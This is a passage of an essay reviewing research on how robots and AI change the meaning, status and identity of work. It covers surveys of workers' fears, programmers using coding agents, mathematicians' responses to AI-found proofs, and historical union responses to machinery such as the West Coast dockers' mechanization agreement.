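Selection could bias the result in the other direction. The survey covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out those who lost their jobs to robots or quit because the work had become unbearable, and the workers who remain may be those who mind least. To check whether people get used to robots, Nikolova and colleagues compared newcomers with long-serving staff and found similar effects in both. Following the same workers for years would be a better check, but each round of the survey sampled different people.

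Meaning fell about equally for workers of every skill level, while autonomy fell mainly among those doing repetitive tasks. Robots did not reduce autonomy among people who worked with computers. The researchers take this group to be the workers who control the machines, though using a computer at work doesn't necessarily involve controlling a robot.

Such differences can arise inside one workplace. The working-paper version, *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023), recounts a case study by Barrett and colleagues of a drug-dispensing robot in a hospital pharmacy. Pharmacists got their medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants, who used to know where every medicine belonged, now loaded packets where the robot directed them. The technicians gained the most status, partly because only they had permission to repair the robot, which often jammed. The assistants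 were not allowed to repair it even when they knew how. The printers' status had come partly from a similar rule.

*Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' own summary, published by Brookings, says it is unclear whether the findings will hold for newer technologies. Industrial robots mostly lift, weld and pack, while AI affects different jobs, which people like more on average.

### Is AI taking the good parts?

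O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared two measures of automation across the same 417 occupations, using ratings of job satisfaction and meaning from surveys by Payscale, a salary data company. The jobs most open to automation according to Frey and Osborne's estimates, which use 2013 data, were the less satisfying and meaningful ones. That relationship weakened or even slightly reversed on a 2023 measure of exposure to language models, where the exposed occupations now included teachers, therapists and senior executives.

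Some of the change may come from how exposure is measured, as with the similar shift from low-paid to high-paid jobs. The 2023 measure is based on how much faster AI could make a job's tasks, so a therapist who uses AI to write up notes counts as exposed even if no patient wants to talk to an AI.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks that people in their occupations do on a computer at least once a week. The workers rated how much each task felt pointless, gave them freedom, made them happy or built relationships, among other things. The researchers classed a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index that compares job tasks with AI patents.

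Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, meeting people and building relationships. AI may therefore take over a teacher's lesson planning but not the time with pupils. The teacher would lose some freedom and creativity but keep the social contact and purpose on Jahoda's list. This would benefit a teacher who loves the classroom and hates planning, but might not benefit one who went into teaching for the subject.

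The 171 tasks include almost no manual work, and a patent does not mean that anyone uses the invention. Ranjit and colleagues used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. These ratings matched the workers' reasonably well, but the models' ratings may reflect what people usually write about a task rather than how it feels to do it. The human ratings are better evidence, though there are far fewer of them.

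In the same study, developers aimed for AI systems that were polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Workers could lose some of the freedom that made a task enjoyable if an imaginative system supplies the ideas and a strict one enforces the procedure. This is an inference, because the participants did not use the systems they described.

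### What people would accept to leave their jobs

In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyses the results. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey. In all four countries, far more people called work important to their personal identity than unimportant. The difference was 52 percentage points in Britain and Denmark, 62 in the United States and 90 in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates in office jobs.

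Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what they rated most important in a job. He then asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to quit, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent. He also asked what they would do with their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income.

| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit (% of salary) | Would refuse even 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business |
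|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

These groups were spread evenly across incomes. Purpose came first for 32 per cent of low earners and 34 per cent of high earners, and for 33 per cent of craft workers compared with 38 per cent of professionals. If AI takes meaning out of work, many low earners and craft workers would lose something they value, as would many professionals.

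It is less certain that about three quarters of workers are motivated mainly by something other than money. Nearly a third of the workers gave their highest rating to two or three of the categories, and Jacobs usually broke the tie in favour of the category that fewer workers had rated that highly. A worker who called both pay and purpose "very important" therefore usually counted as motivated by purpose. The rule is defensible for comparing the groups, but another rule could have put considerably more workers in the group that cares most about pay.

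The model behind the question about quitting is simple. In slightly different notation from the paper's:

income needed to quit = salary + (*W* − *N*) ÷ *a*

*W* is the value of everything besides pay that a person gets from the job, *N* is the value of what they would have without the job, and *a* is the value of an extra dollar. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and would quit for an income of $48,000 values life without the job at $12,000 a year more than the job's non-monetary benefits. The median across all workers was 80 per cent of salary, as in this example, and about three quarters would leave for an income equal to their full salary.

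Most people can find their work meaningful and still prefer to be paid not to do it. Leaving a job does not have to mean giving up work. Many respondents said they would look for another job or start a business, and 57 per cent of those who valued purpose most said they would volunteer or care for someone.

Workers who cared most about status were the most willing to leave. They were also the most confident of finding an equally good job, so perhaps they think they can take their status with them, which is harder to do with an attachment to the work itself. However, Jacobs measured interest in status with a single question, and people may be reluctant to admit how much they care about it.

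After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, workers who valued purpose most wanted only 1.85 percentage points more salary to quit than those who valued pay most. That estimate excludes everyone who refused every offer. With a method that includes them, the difference is 5.77 points, or about $3,500 a year on a salary of $60,000. This is a modest sum for something people describe as central to their identity. The fifth of workers who refused even the 120 per cent offer may want much more money to quit, or may refuse any amount, and the survey cannot show which.

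Workers who thought AI more likely to replace them asked for less money to quit. Gans's theory would predict this, because workers give up less meaning when they leave work a machine could do. The link was also stronger among those who valued purpose than among those who valued pay. But it was at least as strong among those who valued community, which the theory does not explain. A simpler possible explanation is that a guaranteed income looks more attractive to someone who expects to lose their job anyway.

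Reverse causation is a problem throughout the survey, because dull jobs may lead people to care mainly about the money. Jacobs found that the difference between the purpose and pay groups remained after he adjusted for job satisfaction, which makes reverse causation less likely, but a survey taken at one time cannot rule it out. The income was also hypothetical, and people are not always good at predicting how they would feel without a job; Jahoda's unemployed villagers, for example, had not expected to stop reading.

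The Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, two nonprofits, polled more than 1,000 people from 60 countries. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 52 per cent would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent in one with guaranteed income. This does not necessarily contradict the willingness to leave described above, because "guaranteed income" could mean a small payment that a later government might cut, whereas Jacobs offered people most or all of their own salary. Respondents may have chosen jobs because they trusted them more as a source of money. The sample also averages fewer than 20 people per country, so it is a poor guide to opinion in any one of them.

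In the same poll, 40 per cent thought their job was likely to be automated within ten years, and only 21 per cent thought it should be.

### Who fears losing work

On average, American workers estimate that they have a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 25,146 people in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, but asked everyone this question only in the last round.

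For comparison, American workers surveyed in 2024 put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13 per cent over one year. If that risk stayed the same, it would come to about 24 per cent over two years, so workers now rate the chance of losing a job to AI alone almost as high as they then rated the chance of losing one for any reason. Individual estimates varied widely. More than half of the people who did not use AI at work put the chance below 5 per cent, while a minority thought they would probably lose their job.

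People who used AI at work were more fearful, giving an average answer of 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent among those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with an answer 3.2 percentage points higher. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what AI can do by watching it do the central part of their job. Employers may also push AI hardest in the jobs they hope to cut, in which case heavy users would be right to worry for other reasons.

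The researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements in exposed occupations, and they conclude that the fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is premature for the latest answers, because a prediction made in March 2026 that AI would take the respondent's job within two years could come true as late as March 2028.

In Britain, by contrast, frequent users of generative AI were less likely than non-users to see it as a threat to their job security. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes a YouGov survey of 1,061 people in March 2025, in which 18 per cent of frequent users saw such a threat, compared with 49 per cent of non-users.

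The two questions differ enough to explain part of this. A programmer might think they have a one in four chance of losing their job and still see AI as an opportunity, because the same skills could lead to a better one. In Jacobs's survey, for example, 54 per cent of status-minded workers who expected AI to replace them still thought it would increase the work available in their industry. British users were also younger on average, and younger people may feel more able to change careers. Nearly nine in ten respondents over 65 did not use AI.

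Class differences also depend on the question. In the University of Exeter survey, 58 per cent of people who identified as working class saw AI as a threat, compared with 33 per cent of those who identified as middle class. Professionals and managers were less worried than administrative, sales and manual workers. But when Jacobs asked people how likely AI was to replace their own jobs within ten years, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

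White-collar workers may well expect more change and fear it less, since they tend to have savings and qualifications that would help them find other work. Manual workers might be thinking about the whole economy, or about earlier machines, when they call AI a threat. The surveys were also more than a year apart and covered different sets of countries, so some of the difference could reflect advances in AI between the two.

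Fear of being replaced by AI can harm workers even if they keep their jobs. SmarterArticles reports on a study, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026, that surveyed the same technology employees twice. Those who saw a greater risk of displacement by AI were more prone to burnout, apparently because they overworked to protect themselves, which the researchers call defensive workaholism. The link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful.

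Surveying the same people twice helps to establish whether fear or burnout came first, but it does not rule out other causes. A bad manager, for example, could make someone feel both replaceable and exhausted. The employees also supplied all the answers themselves, and someone in low spirits may answer every question gloomily, which would create a link between fear and burnout even if neither caused the other. Records of hours worked and sick leave would be a useful check.

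For an earlier paper, *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), Ben Armstrong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries about robots and AI, and found more favourable views. More workers expected benefits than harms for their safety, pay and autonomy. Those who solved complex problems or felt valued by their employer were especially positive, but more educated workers sometimes had more negative views.

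Armstrong and colleagues asked about robots as well as AI, and about particular aspects of a job rather than the risk of losing it, so the later surveys do not necessarily show that workers have since turned against AI. A worker can expect AI to make work safer and better paid for those who keep their jobs, and also expect to lose their own.

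## Programmers, mathematicians and other professions using AI

Large surveys reduce a worker's view of AI to a few numbers. Researchers who spend an hour with one programmer, or months inside one company, can find out exactly what workers miss. But their samples are small, and their findings soon become outdated because the tools keep changing.

### Programmers in 2023

For *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain* (2024), Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn interviewed eleven engineers between June and August 2023 at a medium-sized American software company they call SoftCloud. Six were juniors with less than five years' experience. At the time, the engineers used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot mostly for explanations and short pieces of code, and company rules restricted even these uses.

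The junior programmers worried that they would never become good at programming. One tried to think each problem through before asking ChatGPT, because going straight to it "harms me in the long run". The seniors felt little threat to their own competence, but worried about having to answer for code that juniors had pasted in without understanding it. They also thought juniors were careless, while juniors thought seniors were stuck in an old way of programming.

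Junior engineers protected their occupational identity by calling AI just another tool and keeping it for dull tasks, while seniors did so by stressing that someone had to watch the juniors and take responsibility. Engineers in both groups also thought AI threatened other people rather than themselves. One junior was concerned "not for myself, but for people who come after me", and seniors mentioned juniors and customer support staff.

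It is hard to tell how much of this was self-protection. In 2023 ChatGPT could not do most of a senior engineer's job, so the seniors may simply have been right. A later version of the study, *Tensions of Occupational Identity and Patterns of Identity Protection* (Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn, 2025), still describes its insights as preliminary. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) points out that an eleven-interview study of this kind covers few people in one organisation and does not compare roles.

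### Programmers with coding agents

By 2025 programmers could hand over whole tasks to AI. That August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). By then its coding agent, Claude Code, could take about 20 steps in a row, such as editing a file or running a program, before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

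The engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One had programmed for 25 years and called the change "the end of an era". Another had expected to be scared or bored but said, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Many also kept the tasks they liked. On average, the engineers said 44 per cent of their work with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Employees elsewhere may have less choice about which tasks they keep. The answers were also not anonymous, so some engineers may have sounded more positive about their employer's product than they felt.

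*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) reports similar enjoyment outside Anthropic. The 13 experienced developers it observed and the 99 it surveyed liked working with agents but kept control of the software's design. Hosanagar and Ahn's students also took pride in stories that AI had drafted from their own outlines.

Engineers in the Anthropic interviews also said they now took many questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. The sociologist Peter Blau observed in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) that officials in a government office gained respect by advising their colleagues. If the same is true of programmers, AI removes one everyday way for senior programmers to earn respect for their skill. However, about half of those interviewed said collaboration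 in their team had not changed.

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people in several roles at a Danish software firm with 1,200 employees. The interviews took place in 2026, about a year after the firm had begun to introduce AI. Most of the people interviewed used Claude Code or Claude Desktop, and 19 had worked in the industry for at least ten years. The table shows how many people in each role described each kind of difficulty.

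| Role | Interviewed | Disrupted craft identity | Loss of meaning | Anxiety about accountability | Heavier mental load | Distress about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Architects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Testers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

One engineer said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". Writing code was less central to the identity of software architects, who plan the structure of a program and leave most of the coding to others. One architect complained that he was now "just a prompt monkey", but he was also pleased to have "a developer in my back pocket" that could build his prototypes.

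A single remark was enough for a person to be counted in the table, and the interviewers asked directly about concerns and feelings, so the count of ten out of ten engineers does not mean that all of them were in crisis. The contrast with other roles is more informative because the interviewers followed the same guide with everyone, but there were only three testers and three architects.

Some of the distress came from management. The company had defined five levels of AI use, from novice to running agents, and pressed staff to move up. A test manager was sure that fear was part of everyone's motivation to use AI. She also avoided the more advanced uses because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for her than for others, saying that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". AI had made her rank in the firm more important to her without necessarily changing it.

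The experienced engineers in Denmark sound much more troubled than the seniors at SoftCloud did three years earlier. One likely reason is that AI tools had moved from writing short pieces of code to doing work that seniors considered their own. The companies' policies also differed. The Danish firm wanted its staff to use AI more in their daily work, while SoftCloud's rules restricted such use, although one junior there had felt pressed to use AI at the company's hackathons, which are short programming competitions.

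Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, also found that programmers' perceptions of working with AI vary with experience. Between June and September 2026, 48 people, 33 of them professional engineers, rated 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. With AI they reported less deep focus, less control over code and design, fewer technical conversations with colleagues and more switching between tasks. The differences were larger among those who had programmed for five years or more. But 12 of the 14 less experienced people had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they may have reported smaller differences because they had little to compare it with.

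For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. They describe a shift towards "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. According to Mali and colleagues' summary of the results, 84 per cent reported higher productivity in each survey. But the share who thought AI had worsened their concentration, mental load or feedback on their work rose from 14 to 27 per cent. Average ratings changed little, except for feedback, which improved, so the decline seems to have affected a minority. Vella also wrote the essay about engineers who found their identity in building things, so she already had a view on the subject.

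Pay and rank do not seem to prevent such feelings. Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes highly paid professionals who talk about quitting to start a goat farm. His evidence is conversations among his peers, which, like the interviews, show how people in the industry feel but not what outsiders think of them.

### Computing enrolment

If young people thought less of programming, fewer of them might choose to study it. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year American colleges and 12.3 per cent at two-year ones. Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 10.4 per cent. Total college enrolment, meanwhile, rose by 0.2 per cent, and enrolment in health programmes at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 per cent.

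Computer science enrollment also fell in 2025, after a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 undergraduates in the subject in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, which was still nearly twice as many as ten years earlier.

Students also choose subjects for the jobs and pay they lead to. American computing enrolment fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000, before AI could write software. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) quotes someone saying computer science is no longer "the ticket to the American dream", a remark more about prospects than respect. People can admire an occupation and still think it too risky to enter. The Chinese students in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not rate jobs lower in status when dismissal was more likely.

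The fall may also have causes other than AI. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that Holsapple, a researcher at the Clearinghouse, attributed an earlier fall to both AI and a drop in international students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites limits on federal loans for graduate students and general worries about cost. These causes explain the graduate figures better than the fall at two-year colleges, which enrol few international students and no graduate students.

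Some students may have chosen a related subject. The National Student Clearinghouse says that in 2025 students were moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programmes rather than leaving science and technology as a whole. A student who picks data science over computer science may admire programmers as much as ever. Researchers could test this by asking school-leavers to rate software developers' social standing and job prospects separately.

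### What AI proved, and how mathematicians replied

Mathematicians have high standing and have responded publicly to AI. In 2026, AI began to do the work they most admire each other for. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. She also notes that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000 and the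 start of 2026. By her count, AI contributed to solutions of two more within the year.

Nobody will read 17 million lines for insight, so a mathematician can now be certain that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned about this gap in a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published it on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems a week before the declaration.

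The medallists argue that people valued famous problems mainly as landmarks. Anyone who solved one had usually developed new ideas on the way, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. Solving problems was therefore a good proxy for understanding. AI weakens this connection, because a company can announce a solution before anyone has extracted the ideas or cited the earlier work behind it. A company that uses problems as a benchmark gains from the solution alone. The medallists also fear for students, whose supervisors often give them problems to develop their skills.

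The argument that solving problems is not the point of mathematics predates the threat from AI, although a sceptic could object that people who won medals largely for solving hard problems are making it just as machines become good at solving them. The engineers at SoftCloud also tended to see the important part of their job as the part AI could not do. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding. The profession agreed with him in principle but went on giving jobs and prizes mostly for theorems.

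More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on the website Proofs and Prompts. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected there that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

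András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, "me included", fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often confuse this fear with the question of what mathematics is for. He thinks the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. This seems right about the purpose of mathematics, but it is less helpful to someone whose occupational identity depends on making the discoveries.

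The declaration is evidence of alarm, and perhaps of the medallists' continuing prestige, since *Le Monde* printed it and *The Economist* covered it. Few occupations could expect that much attention for a complaint about AI. The declaration provides little evidence of how the public now regards ordinary mathematicians, and no one seems to have surveyed people about this.

### Who gets the credit for a proof

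Mathematicians gain standing among colleagues largely through credit for results. The Leiden Declaration, another 2026 statement, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves that credit for humans. Park Han-woo, a South Korean social scientist, told the news site iNews24 that he reads it as a warning not to let AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility. On this view, an author is someone who can take responsibility for a paper. The proof checker Lean reduces the need for such a person to vouch for the proof, but it cannot check whether the paper properly credits earlier mathematicians.

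For an AI company, publishing a proof can also advertise the model that found it, much as traditional authorship promotes a mathematician's career. But a company gains most by announcing quickly, and Tao and the other medallists say that solutions announced in a rush raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

Some mathematicians now state in their papers how they used AI, but the profession has not agreed on rules for doing so. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes checking every new paper in two fields during one week in September for such statements. He also wanted to write politely to some authors about their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, thinks journals should require detailed statements. In his own, he says he used an OpenAI model to find and check facts, and that "All of the writing is human-generated".

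Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving mathematicians no credit for work that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the mathematician did it by hand. Suppose a paper contains a new definition, a long calculation and a routine proof. If AI can do the calculation and the proof, only the definition counts. If next year's tools can also suggest the definition, a similar paper would then get no credit.

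Guo's idea closely resembles Gans's model, in which a worker makes less difference as the machine improves. Gans describes how a worker might feel, whereas Guo would make the idea a rule for judging other people. Under such a rule, mathematicians could lose standing even if their work was as good as before.

Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to judge candidates less by papers and more by talks, discussion and mentoring, and to assess students partly by oral examination. It is harder to use AI to hide gaps in understanding while answering questions at a blackboard. The change would probably favour confident speakers, and people who can travel to give talks, over those who do their best work slowly and alone.

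Papers have also become easier for outsiders to write. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group in South Korea, told iNews24 that more papers now come from people without mathematical training who have used a language model to find a counterexample to some small problem. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts an influx like this when a machine takes over expert tasks. If the influx continues, a published theorem will be weaker evidence of expertise, whatever mathematicians decide about authorship.

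Mathematicians are also correcting papers written by AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a project that Tao announced in October, in which volunteers revise OpenAI's mathematical papers to add missing citations and clarify the proofs. The task resembles Čermoch's post-editing, but the volunteers choose what to work on and no agency sets a rate per page. They also decide when a proof is clear enough, which in Abbott's terms is a claim to authority over the AI's work. The companies also have some influence on the rules, since Anthropic and OpenAI are co-funding a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that will support, among other things, workshops on standards for evaluating AI.

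### Writers and other professionals

One person can see AI as both a helper and a threat, though programmers and mathematicians often describe it as one or the other. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers and measured how much each saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator.

Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but did less to maintain their own skills. Those who saw it as a rival practised more and relied more on other writers, but were less satisfied and under more strain. Writers who strongly held both views reported high productivity and kept up their skills, though they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator.

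Varanasi and colleagues conclude that a balance of the two attitudes is best, and suggest designing AI tools that create some friction. A single survey cannot establish that. Ambitious writers may both compete with AI and use it heavily, and they would probably practise more than others anyway. The lower satisfaction is also a drawback that a writer who values enjoyment above output might not accept. Screenwriters have dealt with the rivalry collectively, through their contracts.

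The value of skills within a profession can change too. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* draws on interviews with 38 professionals in the Netherlands, including lecturers, consultants, engineers and lawyers. Some had learned from AI, and others could do less without it. Some also said that certain skills now mattered less because AI could do the task, while other skills mattered more. A skill can therefore lose value even when a person is as good at it as ever, as happened to one Danish engineer who had been proud of navigating code quickly.

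In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists, who were among the best-paid doctors. Their licence and legal responsibility may have protected them, which would fit Weeden's theory, but they also do much besides reading scans, and demand for scans has grown.

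### Go, chess and the value of the performer

Professional board game players have lived with stronger machines for longer than any of these groups. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016.

Human chess kept its audience after programs surpassed the best players. Chess.com, the largest site for playing the game, passed 100 million members in December 2022. Two years later, Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for the world title and a prize fund of $2.5 million, although a free program on a phone could have beaten either of them. Far fewer people watch the championships that chess programs play against each other. The growth of human chess shows that strong machines need not ruin a game, but not that they are good for one, because the pandemic, a popular television drama and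 online streaming all helped.

Go players also learned from AI programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs like AlphaGo appeared, the professionals played better and tried more new moves.

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. The work had lost some of its meaning, but his prestige, as far as anyone can tell, had not declined. He remained famous and admired, and his one win against AlphaGo is among the best-known games ever played.

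Chess spectators want to see what a person can do, while a company that orders software mostly wants the software. Chess organisers therefore search players for hidden devices and treat help from a program as cheating, while the Danish software firm pressed its staff to use AI more. In mathematics the rules on AI are still in dispute, partly because a theorem is useful whoever proves it, but jobs and medals go to the person who proved it.

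In many occupations, customers care partly about the result and partly about who does the work. Readers may want a novel by a particular author but not care who wrote their washing machine's instructions, and patients may want a doctor's attention as well as a correct diagnosis. Readers in Abel and Johnson's study would pay as much for a story they thought ChatGPT had written as for one they thought a person had written, but the supposed human author was a stranger to them. Customers' interest in who does the work gives the least protection to workers they never meet, such as most programmers and translators.

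Turning more skilled work into a performance for spectators would help only some workers. Millions of people play chess, but only a small number earn a living from tournaments, because spectators mostly want to watch the best. Many other chess professionals teach for a living, which depends on pupils still wanting to become good at the game.

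## Institutions that protected the dignity of skilled workers

Workers who never meet their customers rely mainly on institutions such as unions, labour laws and training systems to protect them. These institutions can protect one part of a job while another is lost. The New York printers' union, for example, secured its members' full pay, but they had almost no work. This section therefore judges every case by whether existing workers kept their security, pay, discretion, voice and a recognised title, and whether newcomers could still enter a trade worth learning.

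### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

In *Union Policies and Industrial Management* (1941), the economist Sumner Slichter described three union responses to machines: obstruction, or trying to keep the machine out; competition, or accepting lower wages so that handwork could compete; and control, or getting union members to run the machine. In 1926, Barnett had compared the Linotype with a stone-planing machine and two bottle-making machines. Old and powerful unions represented the workers in all four cases, but the results differed widely.

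The stonecutters chose to obstruct the planer. Chicago's union began a campaign against it, and unions in other cities followed. Some banned the machine, some also refused planed stone from elsewhere, and others limited how many planers an employer could have for each hand cutter. Employers moved the work to non-union plants or hired non-union men. Between 1900 and 1910, about half of the stonecutters in the United States probably lost their place in the trade.

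Two unions responded to the semi-automatic bottle machine in opposite ways. The Flint Glass Workers demanded the same piece rates on the machine as for handwork, which removed much of the reason to buy it, and employers took the work elsewhere. The Glass Bottle Blowers accepted the machine, and their members' wages and hours improved about as fast as those in similar trades. This comparison favours trying to control how a machine is used over obstructing it, but the Bottle Blowers also had an easier problem, because the machine affected only a small part of their trade and demand for glass containers was growing quickly.

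The Bottle Blowers' union could not keep its members' work by accepting lower rates. One maker of fruit jars got the union to cut its rates by 45 per cent, but installed machinery the following year. The later Owens machine made bottles automatically and needed no glass-blowing skill. From 1909 the union accepted lower rates on the types of bottle that the machine could make, but the hand plants soon lost that work. Between 1907 and 1924, the number of blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 to about 1,500. Their wages hardly rose, while those of most American workers more than doubled.

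Union control of the new machines would not have saved many of these workers' jobs. Suppose a trade has 1,000 craftsmen, demand stays the same and the union wins every job on the new machine. If each operator does the work of four craftsmen, as on the Linotype, 250 people keep their jobs, but only 50 do if each operator does the work of 20.

Barnett concluded that unions could do little to change how many people lost their trade. The power of the machine, how fast it spread and how much demand grew mattered much more. Unions did better at protecting the wages of those who remained. Stonecutters' pay rose almost as fast as pay in similar trades even as half of them left, because they worked for contractors with little equipment and had the support of other building unions. Bottle manufacturers, however, had invested heavily in hand plants and threatened to break with the union unless it cut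 its rates.

Obstruction may also look worse than it was. In the model in *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994), a union is more likely to oppose new technology when it puts jobs ahead of wages and expects lower costs to create little extra demand for labour. The stonecutters were in roughly that position, since the planer brought no growth in production. Their trade might have shrunk just as much under another policy, and four machines are too few to separate the effects of a union's policy from those of its circumstances.

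Barnett thought the most effective way to limit displacement was to take fewer apprentices. The printers had used a version of this policy to keep the Linotype for themselves. In bottle blowing, it would also have helped the people it turned away, because many of the apprentices who started between 1908 and 1912 later had to leave the trade.

### The West Coast dockers

In the 1950s, dockers on the American Pacific coast had unusual control over their work. Employers had to hire them through a hall that shared out the jobs, and the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had struck repeatedly to keep each sling load below 2,100 pounds. Gangs of eight often did work that needed only two to four people at a time. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, half the gang worked while the other half drank coffee and played cards.

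The union's leaders expected machines to end this sooner or later, so they decided to sell the work rules while the rules were still worth something. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) reproduces the contract they signed on 18 October 1960. The contract let employers use labour-saving devices, change methods and stop hiring "unnecessary men". It banned speed-up, but defined it as an onerous load on an individual worker, so higher output from machinery or better organisation did not count.

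In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million already in hand, the fund totaled $29 million. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's contribution.

The fund covered only men who already had full registration. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971), a retiring docker could take $7,920, either at once or as 36 monthly payments of $220, on top of his ordinary pension. Those who stayed had a guaranteed weekly income if mechanisation cut their hours below 35 a week, but not if a business slump did.

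Trade boomed in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the guarantee never had to pay out. When the contract expired in 1966, the union gave up the guarantee and divided the unspent money among eligible members, who got $1,223 each. The new contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000, so dockers near retirement had gained several times as much as those with decades of work ahead. Some younger men called it an "old man's contract". Carlsson reports that over a third of dockers had voted against the original deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

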